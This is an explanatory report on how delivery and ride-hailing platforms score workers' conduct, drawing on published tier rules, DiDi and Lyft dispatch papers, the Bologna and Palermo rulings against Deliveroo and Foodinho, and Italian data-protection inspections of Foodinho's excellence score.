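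Couriers can see their own points in the app, but the help page doesn't give the weights. DoorDash published the weights for an earlier, four-input version in *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible*, from about December 2024. Completion counted for 35 points, punctuality for 30, acceptance for 25 and customer rating for 10. Silver began at 60 points, Gold at 65 and Platinum at 75. A courier with no points for acceptance could still reach Platinum, but only with full points for everything else.

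According to the undated *New York City Dasher Rewards Program*, DoorDash sets a separate minimum for each measure in New York City instead of combining them into a total score. A courier with 84% acceptance therefore can't reach Gold, however punctual they are. Platinum also requires 200 deliveries in the last 30 days, which is ten a day for someone who works 20 days. A courier who has been ill for two weeks of that period would have to make 12 or 13 on every remaining day.

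| Programme | Tier | Minimum acceptance | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Pro, original version | Keeping any tier above Blue | 75% (Denver 60%) | Cancellations at most 10%, rating at least 4.75 |
| Uber Eats Pro, California | Gold | 30% | On time 80%, cancellations at most 8%, satisfaction 90%, 15 points |
| Uber Eats Pro, California | Platinum | 50% | On time 90%, cancellations at most 5%, satisfaction 92%, 50 points |
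| DoorDash, New York City | Silver | 65% | Completion 95%, on time 75% |
| DoorDash, New York City | Gold | 85% | Completion 95%, on time 80% |
| DoorDash, New York City | Platinum | 85% | Completion 97%, on time 85%, 200 deliveries in 30 days |

DoorDash has also changed when status matters. Under its *Dasher Rewards Program*, as it stood in June 2026, the rewards could include scheduling work up to six days ahead. Under the newer rating, any courier can go online at any time, which is a clear gain. DoorDash acknowledges that this can increase competition for offers, and adds that higher-status couriers still get priority. Couriers who can't book a shift know that they have missed it, but those who wait 20 minutes for an offer can't tell whether the cause is their status or a slow evening. The app puts a tier icon on high-paying orders that a courier receives through priority, but couriers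 can't see which orders they lost this way.

Couriers earn a "Platinum Pass" for every 200 consecutive deliveries they make at Platinum, the top tier. If their rating later falls to Silver or Gold, the pass restores Platinum status for a week. This would help a courier recovering from a short illness, but not one who hadn't yet earned a pass or had fallen below Silver.

Companies also use these scores to sell subscriptions to customers. Under the undated *DashPass Highly Rated Dashers Benefit Terms & Conditions*, DoorDash is more likely to give orders from certain paying subscribers to couriers with a customer rating of at least 4.7 and a completion rate of at least 95%. Uber similarly advertises priority matching with top-rated drivers as a benefit of Uber One membership. A worker with a low rating can therefore lose orders because of the customer's subscription as well as the worker's own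 tier.

### DiDi's service score and Taskrabbit's search list

Less is public about the service score that DiDi gives its drivers, and the available accounts are second-hand. According to an undated summary of dispatch on the developer site BestHub, the closer driver usually gets the order, but if two drivers are equally far from the passenger, it goes to the one with the higher score. KrASIA's *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps*, also undated, reports that cancelling an order lowers a DiDi driver's ranking and that recovery can take a week of good performance. Neither source gives a threshold.

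How often a tie-breaking score decides who gets an order depends on how precisely the software measures distance. Two drivers are almost never equally far away to the nearest metre, but if the software rounds travel time to the nearest minute, ties will be common in a busy district and the score could decide a large share of orders.

Taskrabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs such as furniture assembly, lets clients choose from a list of workers selected by its algorithm. As of April 2026, Taskrabbit's *How Do I Get More Tasks?* lists the factors as availability, work area, category, price and "business metrics", a term it doesn't define. These metrics might include a worker's cancellations, which would make them a behavioural score, or they might cover only Taskrabbit's profit on the job.

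Taskrabbit also tells workers that they usually need three consecutive free hours to appear in a search. A carer who is free for two hours every weekday morning and two every weekday afternoon could offer 20 hours a week and still not appear. The rule makes sense for a three-hour job but is hard to justify for a 45-minute one.

### What dispatch papers put in the objective

Engineering papers are more precise than help pages, because an algorithm can only maximise a defined quantity. *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how DiDi moved from optimising each batch of matches to using a semi-Markov model, which treats a driver's day as a series of places and times linked by trips of different lengths.

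DiDi's "learning and planning" method of 2018 was an early version. In the learning stage, the software uses past trips to estimate how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. In the planning stage, it scores each possible match. Leaving out a discount for later earnings, the score is:

gain = fare + expected earnings at the destination − expected earnings where the driver is now

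The software then picks the set of matches with the highest total gain. Suppose a €12 trip ends where a driver can expect to earn another €20. Driver A is in the city centre, where the expected earnings are €25, and driver B is in a quiet suburb, where they are €18. The gain is 12 + 20 − 25 = €7 for A and 12 + 20 − 18 = €14 for B, so B is the better match unless a separate penalty for distance outweighs the difference. The formula has no term for a worker's history, so two drivers in the same place at the same time have the same gain, whatever their records.

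Later DiDi papers vary in this respect. The dispatcher that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues described in 2022 multiplies everything by a predicted completion probability. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a system with two simpler objectives, which are to minimise the total pickup distance in off-peak periods and to maximise the total price of the orders served in peak periods. Neither objective contains a worker-history term, but only the off-peak one is about getting a car to the passenger quickly.

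DiDi's 2026 system, GenMatch, replaces the usual formula with a single trained model and includes conduct in its objective. Liu and colleagues define the quality of a set of matches by whether drivers answer, whether either side cancels, how many trips finish, how long pickups take and how much revenue the platform earns. The model predicts answers and cancellations for each pair, combines these predictions with measures such as pickup time and revenue, and uses the result to help choose matches.

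These predictions contribute a lot to the system's performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the training on answers and cancellations in a simulation of one city, the completion ratio fell by 3.15%, the largest drop from any single change they tested there. The experiment doesn't separate the driver's own history from other influences on a refusal, such as distance, but it shows that a platform has a strong commercial reason to predict how drivers will behave.

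The live tests also show how far such a system can depart from minimising pickup time. In one version, DiDi replaced only the predictions and kept its old formula and matching method. Compared with the existing system, pickup times fell by 4.85%, the completion ratio rose by 1.93% and the total value of completed trips rose by 1.49%. With the full GenMatch system, pickup times fell by only 1.84%, but the completion ratio rose twice as much as in that version and trip value rose by 2.97%. Liu and colleagues prefer the full system, noting that favouring nearby drivers can shorten pickups without maximising completion or sales. That's reasonable, since passengers presumably care whether the car arrives at all. But if a company ran the full system and told drivers that it simply minimised pickup time, the description would be wrong.

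Ekbatani and colleagues describe Lyft's match score as depending on factors such as predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and how fully drivers' time is used. They don't list past refusals or cancellations among these factors. However, their baseline multiplies the score by an acceptance probability, which could depend on a driver's record.

### How far a published description can be trusted

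The dispatch software a company uses may differ from the method described in its paper. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested their dispatcher for two weeks in five cities, but for technical and business reasons they used a limited version of the algorithm. GenMatch runs only after an earlier system has removed some driver-order pairs based on pickup distance, service range and "other business rules". Liu and colleagues treat that earlier system as outside the scope of their work. Those rules could include a minimum service score, but readers of the paper would have no way of knowing.

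Help pages may not cover all the rules a courier works under. DoorDash reserves the right to change its rewards for "limited cohorts" of couriers, and Uber warns that it may test features and pricing that its matching page doesn't describe. Either company could therefore apply different rules to two couriers in the same city without contradicting its published policy.

I would still give these pages considerable weight when a company admits something awkward.

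DoorDash says that couriers without status wait longest, and it has little reason to make this up. But the statement doesn't specify how much longer they wait, and a published list of inputs can't prove that the system uses no others.

### Rewards that workers may ignore

Companies present the tiers as incentives. DoorDash tells couriers that they can accept or decline offers according to personal preference. In January 2026 Uber said it had built its new programme on drivers' feedback, and on 11 February it promoted the lower requirements for Gold as giving drivers more flexibility. On this view, a driver who doesn't care about status can carry on as before.

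How convincing this is depends on the threshold. A courier in California can refuse 70% of offers and still meet the acceptance requirement for Gold, which leaves plenty of freedom. A DoorDash courier in New York City who wants Gold can refuse only 15%. Uber's original programme allows a driver trying to move up to cancel at most 4% of trips. Uber's definitions of these rates exclude some kinds of trip, but make no exception for a driver who cancels because of illness or a call from a child's school.

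A bigger problem is that priority for some couriers can mean fewer orders for others. Suppose 50 couriers share 100 orders in an hour, or two each. If 20 of them gain a status that raises their share to three each, they take 60 orders and leave 40 for the other 30 couriers, who now get 1.33 each. A courier who ignored the programme has lost a third of their orders without changing how they work. Extra orders could prevent this loss, for example if better service attracted more customers, but neither company promises them in its published rules.

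DoorDash warns in a disclosure on the Colorado labour department's website that couriers whose customer rating falls below a minimum may lose access to certain opportunities or have their accounts deactivated.

### Secrecy as protection against gaming

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that workers would manipulate a formula they understood. EU law partly accepts this argument. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) explains that the Platform to Business Regulation, which covers workers who count as business users, requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but not details that would let people game the system.

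The published tiers are evidence against a broad version of the argument. In some cities, Uber and DoorDash tell workers exactly how many refusals or cancellations will cost them a tier, and they continue to use the scores. They want workers to aim for the thresholds. When workers can easily game one measure, a second can often reveal it. A driver who accepts every trip and then cancels the bad ones would raise their acceptance rate, but also their cancellation rate.

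The argument for secrecy is much stronger for fraud detection. Uber can withdraw points that it believes a driver earned through fraud, and a list of the patterns it looks for would mainly help people who fake trips. Companies may also be justified in withholding exact weights when workers could exploit small differences between them.

It is a poor reason for hiding what a score measures. If Taskrabbit's "business metrics" include cancellations, telling workers so would encourage them to cancel less, which Taskrabbit presumably wants. If the metrics measure Taskrabbit's profit on each job, secrecy mainly keeps workers from learning that the list favours the jobs that earn the company most.

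## What Italian courts found in rider rankings

A lawsuit can reveal more about a company's scoring than the help pages and engineering papers it chooses to publish, because the other side can call witnesses, compare the company's statements with each other and ask a judge to draw conclusions from what is missing. Local branches of CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, sued the food delivery companies Deliveroo, in Bologna, and Foodinho (Glovo's Italian company), in Palermo. Both companies let the riders with the best scores book slots first, and both lost, although the unions in Palermo failed on a further claim about face recognition.

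### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

The unions sued in December 2019, and Bologna's court of first instance (the Tribunale di Bologna) ruled on 31 December 2020. An Italian law article, *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), calls this Italy's first ruling on algorithmic discrimination and probably Europe's first.

The two sides agreed about how most of the booking system worked. Each Monday, riders booked work for the following week in three waves. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and the remaining 60% from 17:00.

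Two figures determined a rider's group:

- Reliability measured how often riders worked the slots they had booked. They had to log in within 15 minutes of the start, from inside the zone they had booked, and the app checked their location. Someone who logged in after 16 minutes could still deliver, but Deliveroo counted the slot as missed.
- Participation measured how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

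Deliveroo calculated the statistics over the last 14 days that counted as worked. A rider who cancelled at least 24 hours ahead lost nothing. Deliveroo told the court that later cancellations were harmless too, but it warned riders on its website that late cancellations could lower their statistics, because the day of the cancelled slot counted as one of the 14. Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, eventually accepted that late cancellations could affect participation, though not often. For example, a rider who cancelled a Saturday evening slot that morning could have added a day with no peak hours to their record.

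The window covered days worked, so it could last much longer than a fortnight. A missed Saturday would stay on the record for two weeks if a rider worked every day, but for almost five weeks if a parent worked three days a week. It might stay for 14 weeks if a rider in the last group managed to book only one day a week, unless days worked through free log-in also counted.

The best evidence of how a rider's group affected their hours came from Antonio Prisco, a rider and union activist from Naples. He testified that riders in the first group could book up to 40 hours a week, those in the second 13 to 17, and those in the third one or two, or sometimes none. Late cancellations of weekend slots one July had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. On these figures, that five-point drop reduced the hours he could book by at least 11 a week. This is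 one rider's experience, and Deliveroo's booking records would have given a better average, but Madelli also acknowledged that early access gave riders more choice.

A short illness could cause a drop of that size. If reliability was the share of booked slots worked, a rider who booked 20 slots and missed four during a two-day fever would have fallen from 100% to 80%, just below the figure that left Prisco in the last group.

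*Controvento*, a litigation manual from NIdiL, the CGIL union's branch for non-standard workers, credits Prisco with much of the groundwork. For months Prisco kept a notebook of waiting times, scores and penalties, and collected screenshots and chat messages from other riders. This material helped the unions establish which conduct lowered a score. They couldn't work out the formula from it, and Deliveroo never explained in court how it calculated the statistics. Judge Chiara Zompì held that Deliveroo should have explained this because it was the party with access to the information, and relied on the website and the witnesses instead.

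The ruling covers the booking of slots, not the dispatch of orders. Deliveroo told the court that Frank, its dispatch software, only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics, and Zompì made no finding on how Frank chose between riders. Even so, commentators often connect the ruling with Frank, which is named in the title of Purificato's article.

### Why it mattered that Deliveroo ignored the reason

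Zompì first considered strikes. Riders who strike and stay at home miss the log-in, which lowers their reliability score. If the missed slot is on a weekend evening, their participation score can fall too.

Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and then refuse every order. Zompì rejected this because riders could log in only from the booked zone, so they would have had to turn up for work to strike. Cancelling a day ahead wasn't a reasonable alternative either, because it would have given Deliveroo time to find replacements and Italian law allows strikes without notice.

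The Tribunale di Bologna applied the same reasoning to riders who missed a slot because of illness, disability or the care of a child. A rider at home with a sick child can't travel to the delivery zone to tap a button. There was less evidence about these riders. Most of the testimony was about strikes, and in her formal conclusion Zompì identified workers who take part in union action as the disadvantaged group. The argument for sick riders depends on the rule itself, under which a rider in hospital lost points in the same way as a striker.

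Deliveroo said it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed their slots. Zompì saw this as the source of the discrimination, because it meant treating a rider who was on strike or ill the same as one who had no good reason for the absence.

Deliveroo's own witness, Madelli, undermined the claim that the system had to work this way. Madelli explained that Deliveroo did consider the reason for a missed session in two cases, when an accident had stopped a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. Staff could then use a program that simulated attendance or removed the missed session, so that the rider kept their earlier statistics. This was probably the most damaging evidence against Deliveroo, because it showed that the company could correct a score when it thought an absence was excusable and had chosen not to do so for illness, childcare or strikes.

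To justify its system, Deliveroo argued that it could legitimately track missed log-ins because riders were self-employed, and that releasing unwanted slots to others helped riders as a whole. Zompì found the argument about self-employment too abstract. Zompì did not object to booking systems or to rewards for early cancellation, but did object that riders could not excuse a late cancellation or a missed slot by proving a legally protected reason. Deliveroo could have fixed this with a fairly modest change, by accepting evidence such as a medical certificate and leaving the absence out of the score. Checking certificates would have cost money, but Deliveroo produced no evidence that the cost was excessive.

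Deliveroo also pointed out that nobody had to book, because riders could use free log-in. According to its website, however, free log-in worked only when a zone had a session available. Madelli thought a few slots usually remained, while Prisco had never found one. Zompì concluded that free log-in was probably a marginal route, at least in some places, and that even if it were open, it would not make the booking system lawful. The practical harm would have been smaller if free log-in had been widely available. Deliveroo had log-in records that could have shown how often it was, but Zompì cites no such figures.

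### Union activity as a protected belief

Zompì relied on a January 2020 decision by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, to treat union activity as a protected belief. That court had reasoned that lawmakers would not have listed belief separately from religion if it covered only convictions resembling a religion. It regarded union membership as the practical expression of an ideology, so a company may not disadvantage workers for joining a union or taking part in its activities.

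This matters in practice because the claim then falls under the anti-discrimination procedure, which has an easier burden of proof. Purificato explains that unions can also use this procedure to challenge discrimination against a whole group.

In 2021, the Court of Cassation's joint chambers treated the exercise of union rights as a possible form of belief. The Palermo judge cited that ruling when Foodinho later argued that protecting the right to strike is different from protecting people against discrimination. The ruling also bears on the related objection that a rider who strikes for an extra euro per delivery is pursuing money, not expressing a belief. The view that striking can express a belief is therefore fairly secure in Italy, but courts in other EU countries don't have to follow it.

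Lawyers also disagree about whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. The unions alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking when riders began striking in 2017 and 2018. If Deliveroo designed it to deter strikes, the case looks more like direct discrimination, which a company can rarely justify. Zompì made no finding about Deliveroo's motive and classified the discrimination as indirect. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, classifies it as direct discrimination on union grounds.

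### The €50,000 award and the uncertain appeal

Zompì ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 plus interest for non-financial harm. The money went to the three unions together, not to individual riders. In setting the amount, Zompì took into account that Deliveroo had used the ranking openly, systematically and throughout Italy. Deliveroo also had to publish the ruling on its website and in the app's frequently asked questions, and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*.

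The court did not order Deliveroo to stop using the ranking, because Deliveroo had already dropped it. From 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, statistics no longer affected when riders could open the calendar. Deliveroo asked the court to close the case for that reason. Zompì refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages, and because Deliveroo still denied having discriminated. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but the ruling does not establish why Deliveroo made it. Deliveroo later said that the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

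An individual who can prove discrimination may recover lost pay. NIdiL CGIL describes the case of Fabio Pace, a rider whose contract the delivery company Social Food ended early after he refused to sign a new one based on a collective agreement with another union, UGL. In September 2021 Palermo's Court of Appeal awarded Pace damages and the pay due from 3 November 2020 to 27 June 2021, when his contract would have expired. In the Bologna case no rider had claimed a specific loss, so the court had no lost pay to award.

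Sources conflict on whether an appeal court upheld the Bologna ruling. NIdiL CGIL reports that Bologna's Court of Appeal upheld it on 14 December 2023, in judgment 658/2023. WageIndicator's *Deliveroo convicted of anti-union behaviour* (2023) links the court's December 2023 decision to a different dispute, in which Deliveroo forced riders to accept the UGL agreement under threat of dismissal.

Some details in the union's own manual fit the UGL dispute better than the ranking dispute. The appeal has a 2023 case number, and a lower court had ruled against Deliveroo on the UGL agreement in January 2023, when the ranking order was already two years old. According to the manual, the appeal judges also confirmed an order to stop the conduct, but Zompì had not issued one. The court may have decided both disputes that month, but on this evidence the ranking order is a first-instance ruling, and the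 outcome of any appeal is uncertain.

### Foodinho's excellence score

On 17 November 2023 the Tribunale di Palermo ruled on a similar system, which was still in use. Foodinho gave each courier an excellence score, and couriers with higher scores could book slots earlier. The unions challenged three of the score's four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | Reviews from customers | None, because the unions did not challenge it |
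| Contribution | Deliveries in the last 28 days | Indirect discrimination by disability, age, and personal or family circumstances |
| High-demand hours | Work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays | The same, and also by religion |
| No-shows | Absences from booked slots | Indirect discrimination against couriers who strike |

The judge, Fabio Montalto, considered contribution and high-demand hours together. Both sides agreed that Foodinho didn't know its couriers' personal circumstances. Montalto held that Foodinho could not deliberately ignore those circumstances once it made couriers compete for slots and rewarded the most productive and available. People who are older, have a disability or have caring duties could find it harder to compete.

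This could happen with the 28-day count. A courier who normally makes 60 deliveries a week and misses one week for medical treatment falls from 240 deliveries to 180, even if they are as fast and punctual as before. The score also affects which slots the courier can book next, so a low count may make it harder to catch up.

Some of the findings are better supported than others. A disability that limits someone's hours will often reduce their deliveries, although many disabled couriers may deliver as much as anyone else. For age, Montalto offered little more than the example of younger competitors, and an experienced 55-year-old on a scooter might well outperform a student on a bicycle. Family duties also raise a legal question, because they are not a protected ground of their own. The unions had also alleged discrimination by sex, which could have connected family duties to a protected ground,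 but Montalto's conclusion doesn't name it.

Legal writers call this combination of grounds multi-factor discrimination, as in the title of De Petris (2024), *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*. Treating the grounds together makes sense when the same input affects all of them, but it can hide a weakly supported ground behind a stronger one.

### Saturday evenings and the Sabbath

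The unions argued that the criterion for high-demand hours disadvantaged Muslims and Adventists on Fridays, Jews on Saturdays and Christians on Sundays. Foodinho replied that couriers could combine the work with their religious duties.

Montalto, at the Tribunale di Palermo, accepted the claim at least for Jews who observe the Sabbath. They could still work some high-demand hours, but fewer than other couriers. Montalto thought Muslims and Adventists were probably unaffected, because the high-demand hours fell only on Saturday and Sunday, and that Christians could work on Sundays without breaking the rules of their faith.

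The judge's treatment of Seventh-day Adventists looks mistaken. They observe the Sabbath from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday, so the judge's reasoning about Saturday work should apply to them too. The unions had associated them only with Friday, which may explain the error.

The disadvantage also varies with the season, which Montalto did not discuss. In Palermo the sun sets before 17:00 in late December, so an observant courier can work on Saturday evening. In late June it sets at around 20:30, so the Sabbath takes up much of Saturday's dinner period. Deliveroo's peak window was harder on observant riders because it included Friday evenings, but the Bologna unions had not made a claim about religion.

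### How a courier may strike

The no-show criterion raised the same issue as Deliveroo's reliability figure. Foodinho said that the criterion counted for only 5% of the score and that couriers could strike by checking in and refusing orders, as they had done before. It added that penalising no-shows protected other couriers who wanted the slot.

In Montalto's view, checking in and refusing orders was like going to the workplace and refusing to work, while missing the slot was like staying away. Both were lawful ways to strike, and a company could not make workers use one rather than the other. By ignoring the reason for an absence, Foodinho had treated couriers exercising a right like those who simply didn't turn up.

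The two rulings differ on whether an excuse procedure would solve the problem. Zompì criticised Deliveroo for giving riders no way to justify an absence. Montalto held that letting strikers declare a reason would not be enough, because they can exercise their right to strike without declaring it. A company that followed the Palermo ruling could ask for a medical certificate after an illness, but it might have to disregard all no-shows during a strike, even those of couriers who had overslept rather than joined the strike.

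### The claim that failed

Foodinho made couriers pass a face-recognition check at least once a day to confirm that the account holder was the person using the app. The number of failed attempts it allowed depended on the city:

| City | Failed attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| Padua and Reggio Emilia | 6 |
| Palermo and Genoa | 8 |
| Turin | 17 |
| L'Aquila | 18 |

The unions called this discrimination by geographic origin. They said a courier who ran out of attempts would lose deliveries even in a slot they had already booked. Foodinho said the courier only lost the ability to book new slots until staff had checked the account. Montalto, at the Tribunale di Palermo, found that even Foodinho's version involved a possible disadvantage, but rejected the claim of discrimination.

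Montalto reasoned partly that couriers in different cities don't compete for the same slots, so a courier in Palermo loses nothing when one in Turin gets more attempts. This isn't entirely convincing, because a company can treat two people unequally even if they don't compete. Montalto's other reasons are stronger. The limit depended on where couriers worked, not where they came from, and Foodinho had based it on the illegal account transfers it had found. Eight attempts was also a generous number, and the check served to combat *caporalato*, the exploitation of workers by illegal gangmasters.

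The numbers don't support the unions' suggestion of prejudice against the south either, since Padua and Reggio Emilia, both in the north, had lower limits than Palermo. But the claim was only about the limits in different cities, so Montalto did not have to decide whether the software failed more often for couriers with darker skin. Neither side disputed in this case that face recognition was lawful.

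### Whether someone must have suffered

The main dispute in Palermo was about evidence. The unions did not name any courier who had lost work because of a protected trait, or describe a particular incident. Foodinho argued that a court needs concrete facts, perhaps including statistics, and should not rule on abstract or hypothetical discrimination.

Montalto agreed that claimants need a real interest in the outcome. But Italian law expressly allows unions to sue over collective discrimination when nobody can immediately identify the victims, so it was enough to show that the company's conduct had an actual, concrete potential to cause harm. Zompì had reasoned similarly in Bologna, citing the Court of Justice of the EU's view that discrimination can exist without an identifiable complainant. Prisco came closest to being an identified victim in that case, but the ruling does not link the late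 cancellations that lowered his score to a strike, illness or other protected reason.

This approach has a strong practical argument behind it. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, told the Tribunale di Bologna that riders hesitated to strike because they feared losing future work as well as that day's pay. A rider who stays at work out of fear loses no points, so a search of Deliveroo's records for strikers with reduced scores would miss that rider, even though the ranking had discouraged them from using a legal right.

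Potential harm can range from trivial to severe, and a court that reasons from the rule alone can't tell how severe it is in a particular case. This reasoning also works better for some groups than for others. Every striker who stays at home misses the log-in, so striking almost automatically triggers the no-show criterion. But showing a link between age and the number of deliveries requires averages, and nobody gave the Palermo court any.

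Foodinho's second defence was that the score affected only booking and not the number of orders a courier received, and that few slots filled up. If so, a courier who booked late would usually get the same hours as everyone else.

Montalto held that choosing working hours before others is an advantage even if couriers earn no more from it, because it lets them organise their private lives. The judge also noticed that Foodinho's defence contradicted itself. Foodinho had played down the scarcity of slots, but it justified the no-show penalty by saying that an absent courier takes a place from someone who wants to work, which can happen only if the slot is full.

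This is a good answer to the claim that there was no disadvantage, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage was. Much depends on which slots filled up. Suppose five of 100 weekly slots fill. If they are scattered at random, a late booker can usually take another hour and may hardly notice. If all five are at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday, the late booker loses the busiest hours and the chance to raise the high-demand part of the score. Foodinho could have published or submitted the share of full slots by day and hour, which would have been much more informative than the word "few".

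Both courts therefore had good evidence that the rules could harm protected groups, but weak evidence of how many riders were harmed or how much money they lost. Neither judge needed a figure for individual losses, because the damages went to the unions and were meant partly to deter.

### The stated aim compared with the effect

Foodinho told the Tribunale di Palermo that the score's only purpose was to regulate access to the calendar so that all couriers could receive deliveries according to objective criteria. It presented the disputed rules as protections for couriers.

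The no-show criterion fits that aim fairly well, since discouraging unused bookings can leave more slots for others. The contribution criterion doesn't fit it, because someone who has made many deliveries in the past 28 days has already had plenty of work, and letting them book first does nothing to ensure that everyone gets some. A rotating order would do this better. Montalto found that the score in fact made couriers compete with each other and gave better opportunities to those who were more productive and available.

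Foodinho could have given a more obvious explanation, that it needs enough couriers to deliver weekend dinner orders. Montalto noted that the company had identified no such organisational need and had referred only in general terms to its freedom to run a business. The judge indicated that a specific need could have deserved protection, or at least been weighed against the couriers' interests.

It is unclear why Foodinho didn't make the argument. It may have worried about the separate legal question of whether couriers are really self-employed. Explaining how it steers couriers towards the hours when it needs them could strengthen the case that it organises their work like an employer. Deliveroo had a similar difficulty in Bologna, where it tried to justify its ranking mainly by the riders' self-employed status.

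As a result, neither court assessed a well-documented business case. Suppose a company showed that its ranking had cut no-shows from 10% to 4%, and that excusing illness and strikes would push them back to 9%. A judge would have to weigh late and cancelled deliveries against the harm to protected workers, and might allow at least part of the ranking. If excusing those absences raised no-shows only to 4.5%, the company would struggle to justify not excusing them.

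### From slots to free log-in

Montalto ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination and to consult the unions on a plan to remove its effects. Foodinho also had to pay the unions €40,000, publish the judgment in a national newspaper and post it on its courier recruitment page for at least 30 days. The unions had asked for a compulsory impact assessment of the company's automated systems, but Montalto found no legal basis for ordering one. The judge also refused a €500 penalty for each day of delay, because complying would require Foodinho to reorganise much of its work together with the unions.

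NIdiL CGIL's manual, which covers rulings up to December 2025, lists no appeal against this judgment. The manual does list further litigation over Foodinho's duty to tell unions how much each part of the score counts.

Glovo introduced free log-in in May 2025, according to the same manual. Couriers who can log in without reserving a slot no longer depend on early access to a calendar, which was the advantage at issue in Palermo. But the change came 18 months after the judgment, and the manual doesn't attribute it to the ruling.

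A court in Milan considered the new system on 14 August 2025, in a case about protecting riders from heat. Riccardo Marotta, a workers' safety representative for Palermo and Trapani, wanted Foodinho to consult him on the risks and provide protective equipment. According to NIdiL CGIL's summary of the order, the judge found that Foodinho still organised the work under free log-in, because it tracked riders' locations and used an algorithm to match them with orders. The judge also rejected the argument that riders could stay at home on hot days, since low pay forced them to work. Foodinho had to supply items such as sun cream and insulated bottles, and pay €0.30 per delivery towards water when the temperature reached 25°C. A full judgment in December 2025 confirmed the measures.

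The Milan finding is relevant to hidden scoring because a company can remove booking priority and still control who receives each order. It is not evidence that Glovo still ranks couriers by conduct. The dispute was about heat, and the judge based the finding of algorithmic control on location tracking and order matching, neither of which requires a behavioural score.

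## What inspectors and app analysts found inside courier systems

The judges in Bologna and Palermo had to rely on witnesses and on what the parties filed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, can send inspectors into a company's offices to open its live systems and copy what they find. It has investigated Foodinho twice, issuing *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) after the first investigation and *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) after the second. Independent researchers have also examined Glovo's courier app from the outside.

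### How the inspections worked

Inspectors first visited Foodinho's registered office on 16 and 17 July 2019. They used staff accounts to open Admin, the platform on which Foodinho managed couriers and orders, and took screenshots. Foodinho kept the couriers' scores in a separate Google Docs spreadsheet. The head of operations had access to it, but the general manager's Admin account did not. In August Foodinho sent written descriptions of two algorithms, one for scoring couriers and one for assigning orders. The Spanish data protection authority, which was investigating Foodinho's Spanish parent company, GlovoApp23, later passed on an internal document called "Glovo – Excellence score" that contained some of the formulas.

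The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for Foodinho. Two days later the system sent his account a message that Foodinho had deactivated it for breaking the terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error, but Garante Privacy found that the system automatically sent the same message whenever an account's status changed. A special unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, inspected the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023. Inspectors returned on 26 and 27 July 2023, after the authority received a report about how the courier app handled personal data, and this time they examined the databases behind the app.

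Lying to the authority is a crime in Italy, so Foodinho had a strong reason to answer truthfully. But it didn't own the software, and in 2019 it told inspectors that it could set some local parameters but couldn't change the assignment algorithm, which GlovoApp23 developed and ran. So the inspectors were mostly questioning people who used the system rather than those who wrote it.

### What went into the excellence score

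The weights changed greatly between the two investigations. By 2023 they also varied by city, and Foodinho gave the Florence weights as an example.

| Input | Weight in July 2019 | Weight in Florence, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer feedback | 15% | 33% |
| Restaurant and shop feedback | 5% | Not used |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| "Efficiency": accepting orders and checking in | 35% | Not used |
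| No-shows | Partly covered by efficiency | 5% |

In 2019 couriers could already see their own score and its components, but the detailed rules were more informative. Efficiency, for example, made up more than a third of the score and depended on how many orders a courier refused or gave up. Couriers had 30 seconds to accept an order and could turn on automatic acceptance to improve their score, so this component largely rewarded accepting orders quickly. Italy's ban on cutting riders' work for refusing orders took effect in November 2019, and by 2023 efficiency was no longer part of the score. The timing suggests a connection, but Foodinho may have had other reasons for the change.

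The rule for high-demand hours had a sharp cutoff. According to the parent company's document, a courier needed 60 orders in those hours over 28 days to earn all 35 points. If the courier chose fewer than five high-demand slots in seven days, those slots didn't count. Slots lasted an hour, so at three orders an hour, a courier who worked five high-demand slots every week would deliver 60 orders in four weeks and earn all the points. A courier who worked four a week would deliver 48 and could earn none.

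Foodinho offered customers six reasons for a thumbs-down, but the courier's score was affected only if they said the courier was unprofessional or had carried the products badly. "Order not delivered" and "delivery took too long" did not count. There's a reasonable case for this, because a late meal may be the restaurant's fault, but "unprofessional" is also the option that leaves the most room for a customer's prejudice. Garante Privacy found that only negative feedback changed the score, so praise could not make up for a complaint. The formula it quoted for this covered feedback from restaurants and shops.

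In the 2023 version, each of the four inputs ran from 0 to 5, and recent work counted for more than older work. Foodinho also rescaled the results within each city. If a city's values ranged from 4 to 5, the system spread them out between 0 and 5.

This stretching could make tiny differences matter. If customer ratings in Florence ran from 4.8 to 5, a courier rated 4.9 would land in the middle of the stretched scale, at 2.5. Customer ratings had a weight of 33%, so that courier would lose about 0.83 of the 5 points available. No-shows had a weight of only 5%, so the courier with the worst no-show record in the city would lose at most 0.25 points for it, less than a third as much. In February 2024 Foodinho said it planned to remove the stretching.

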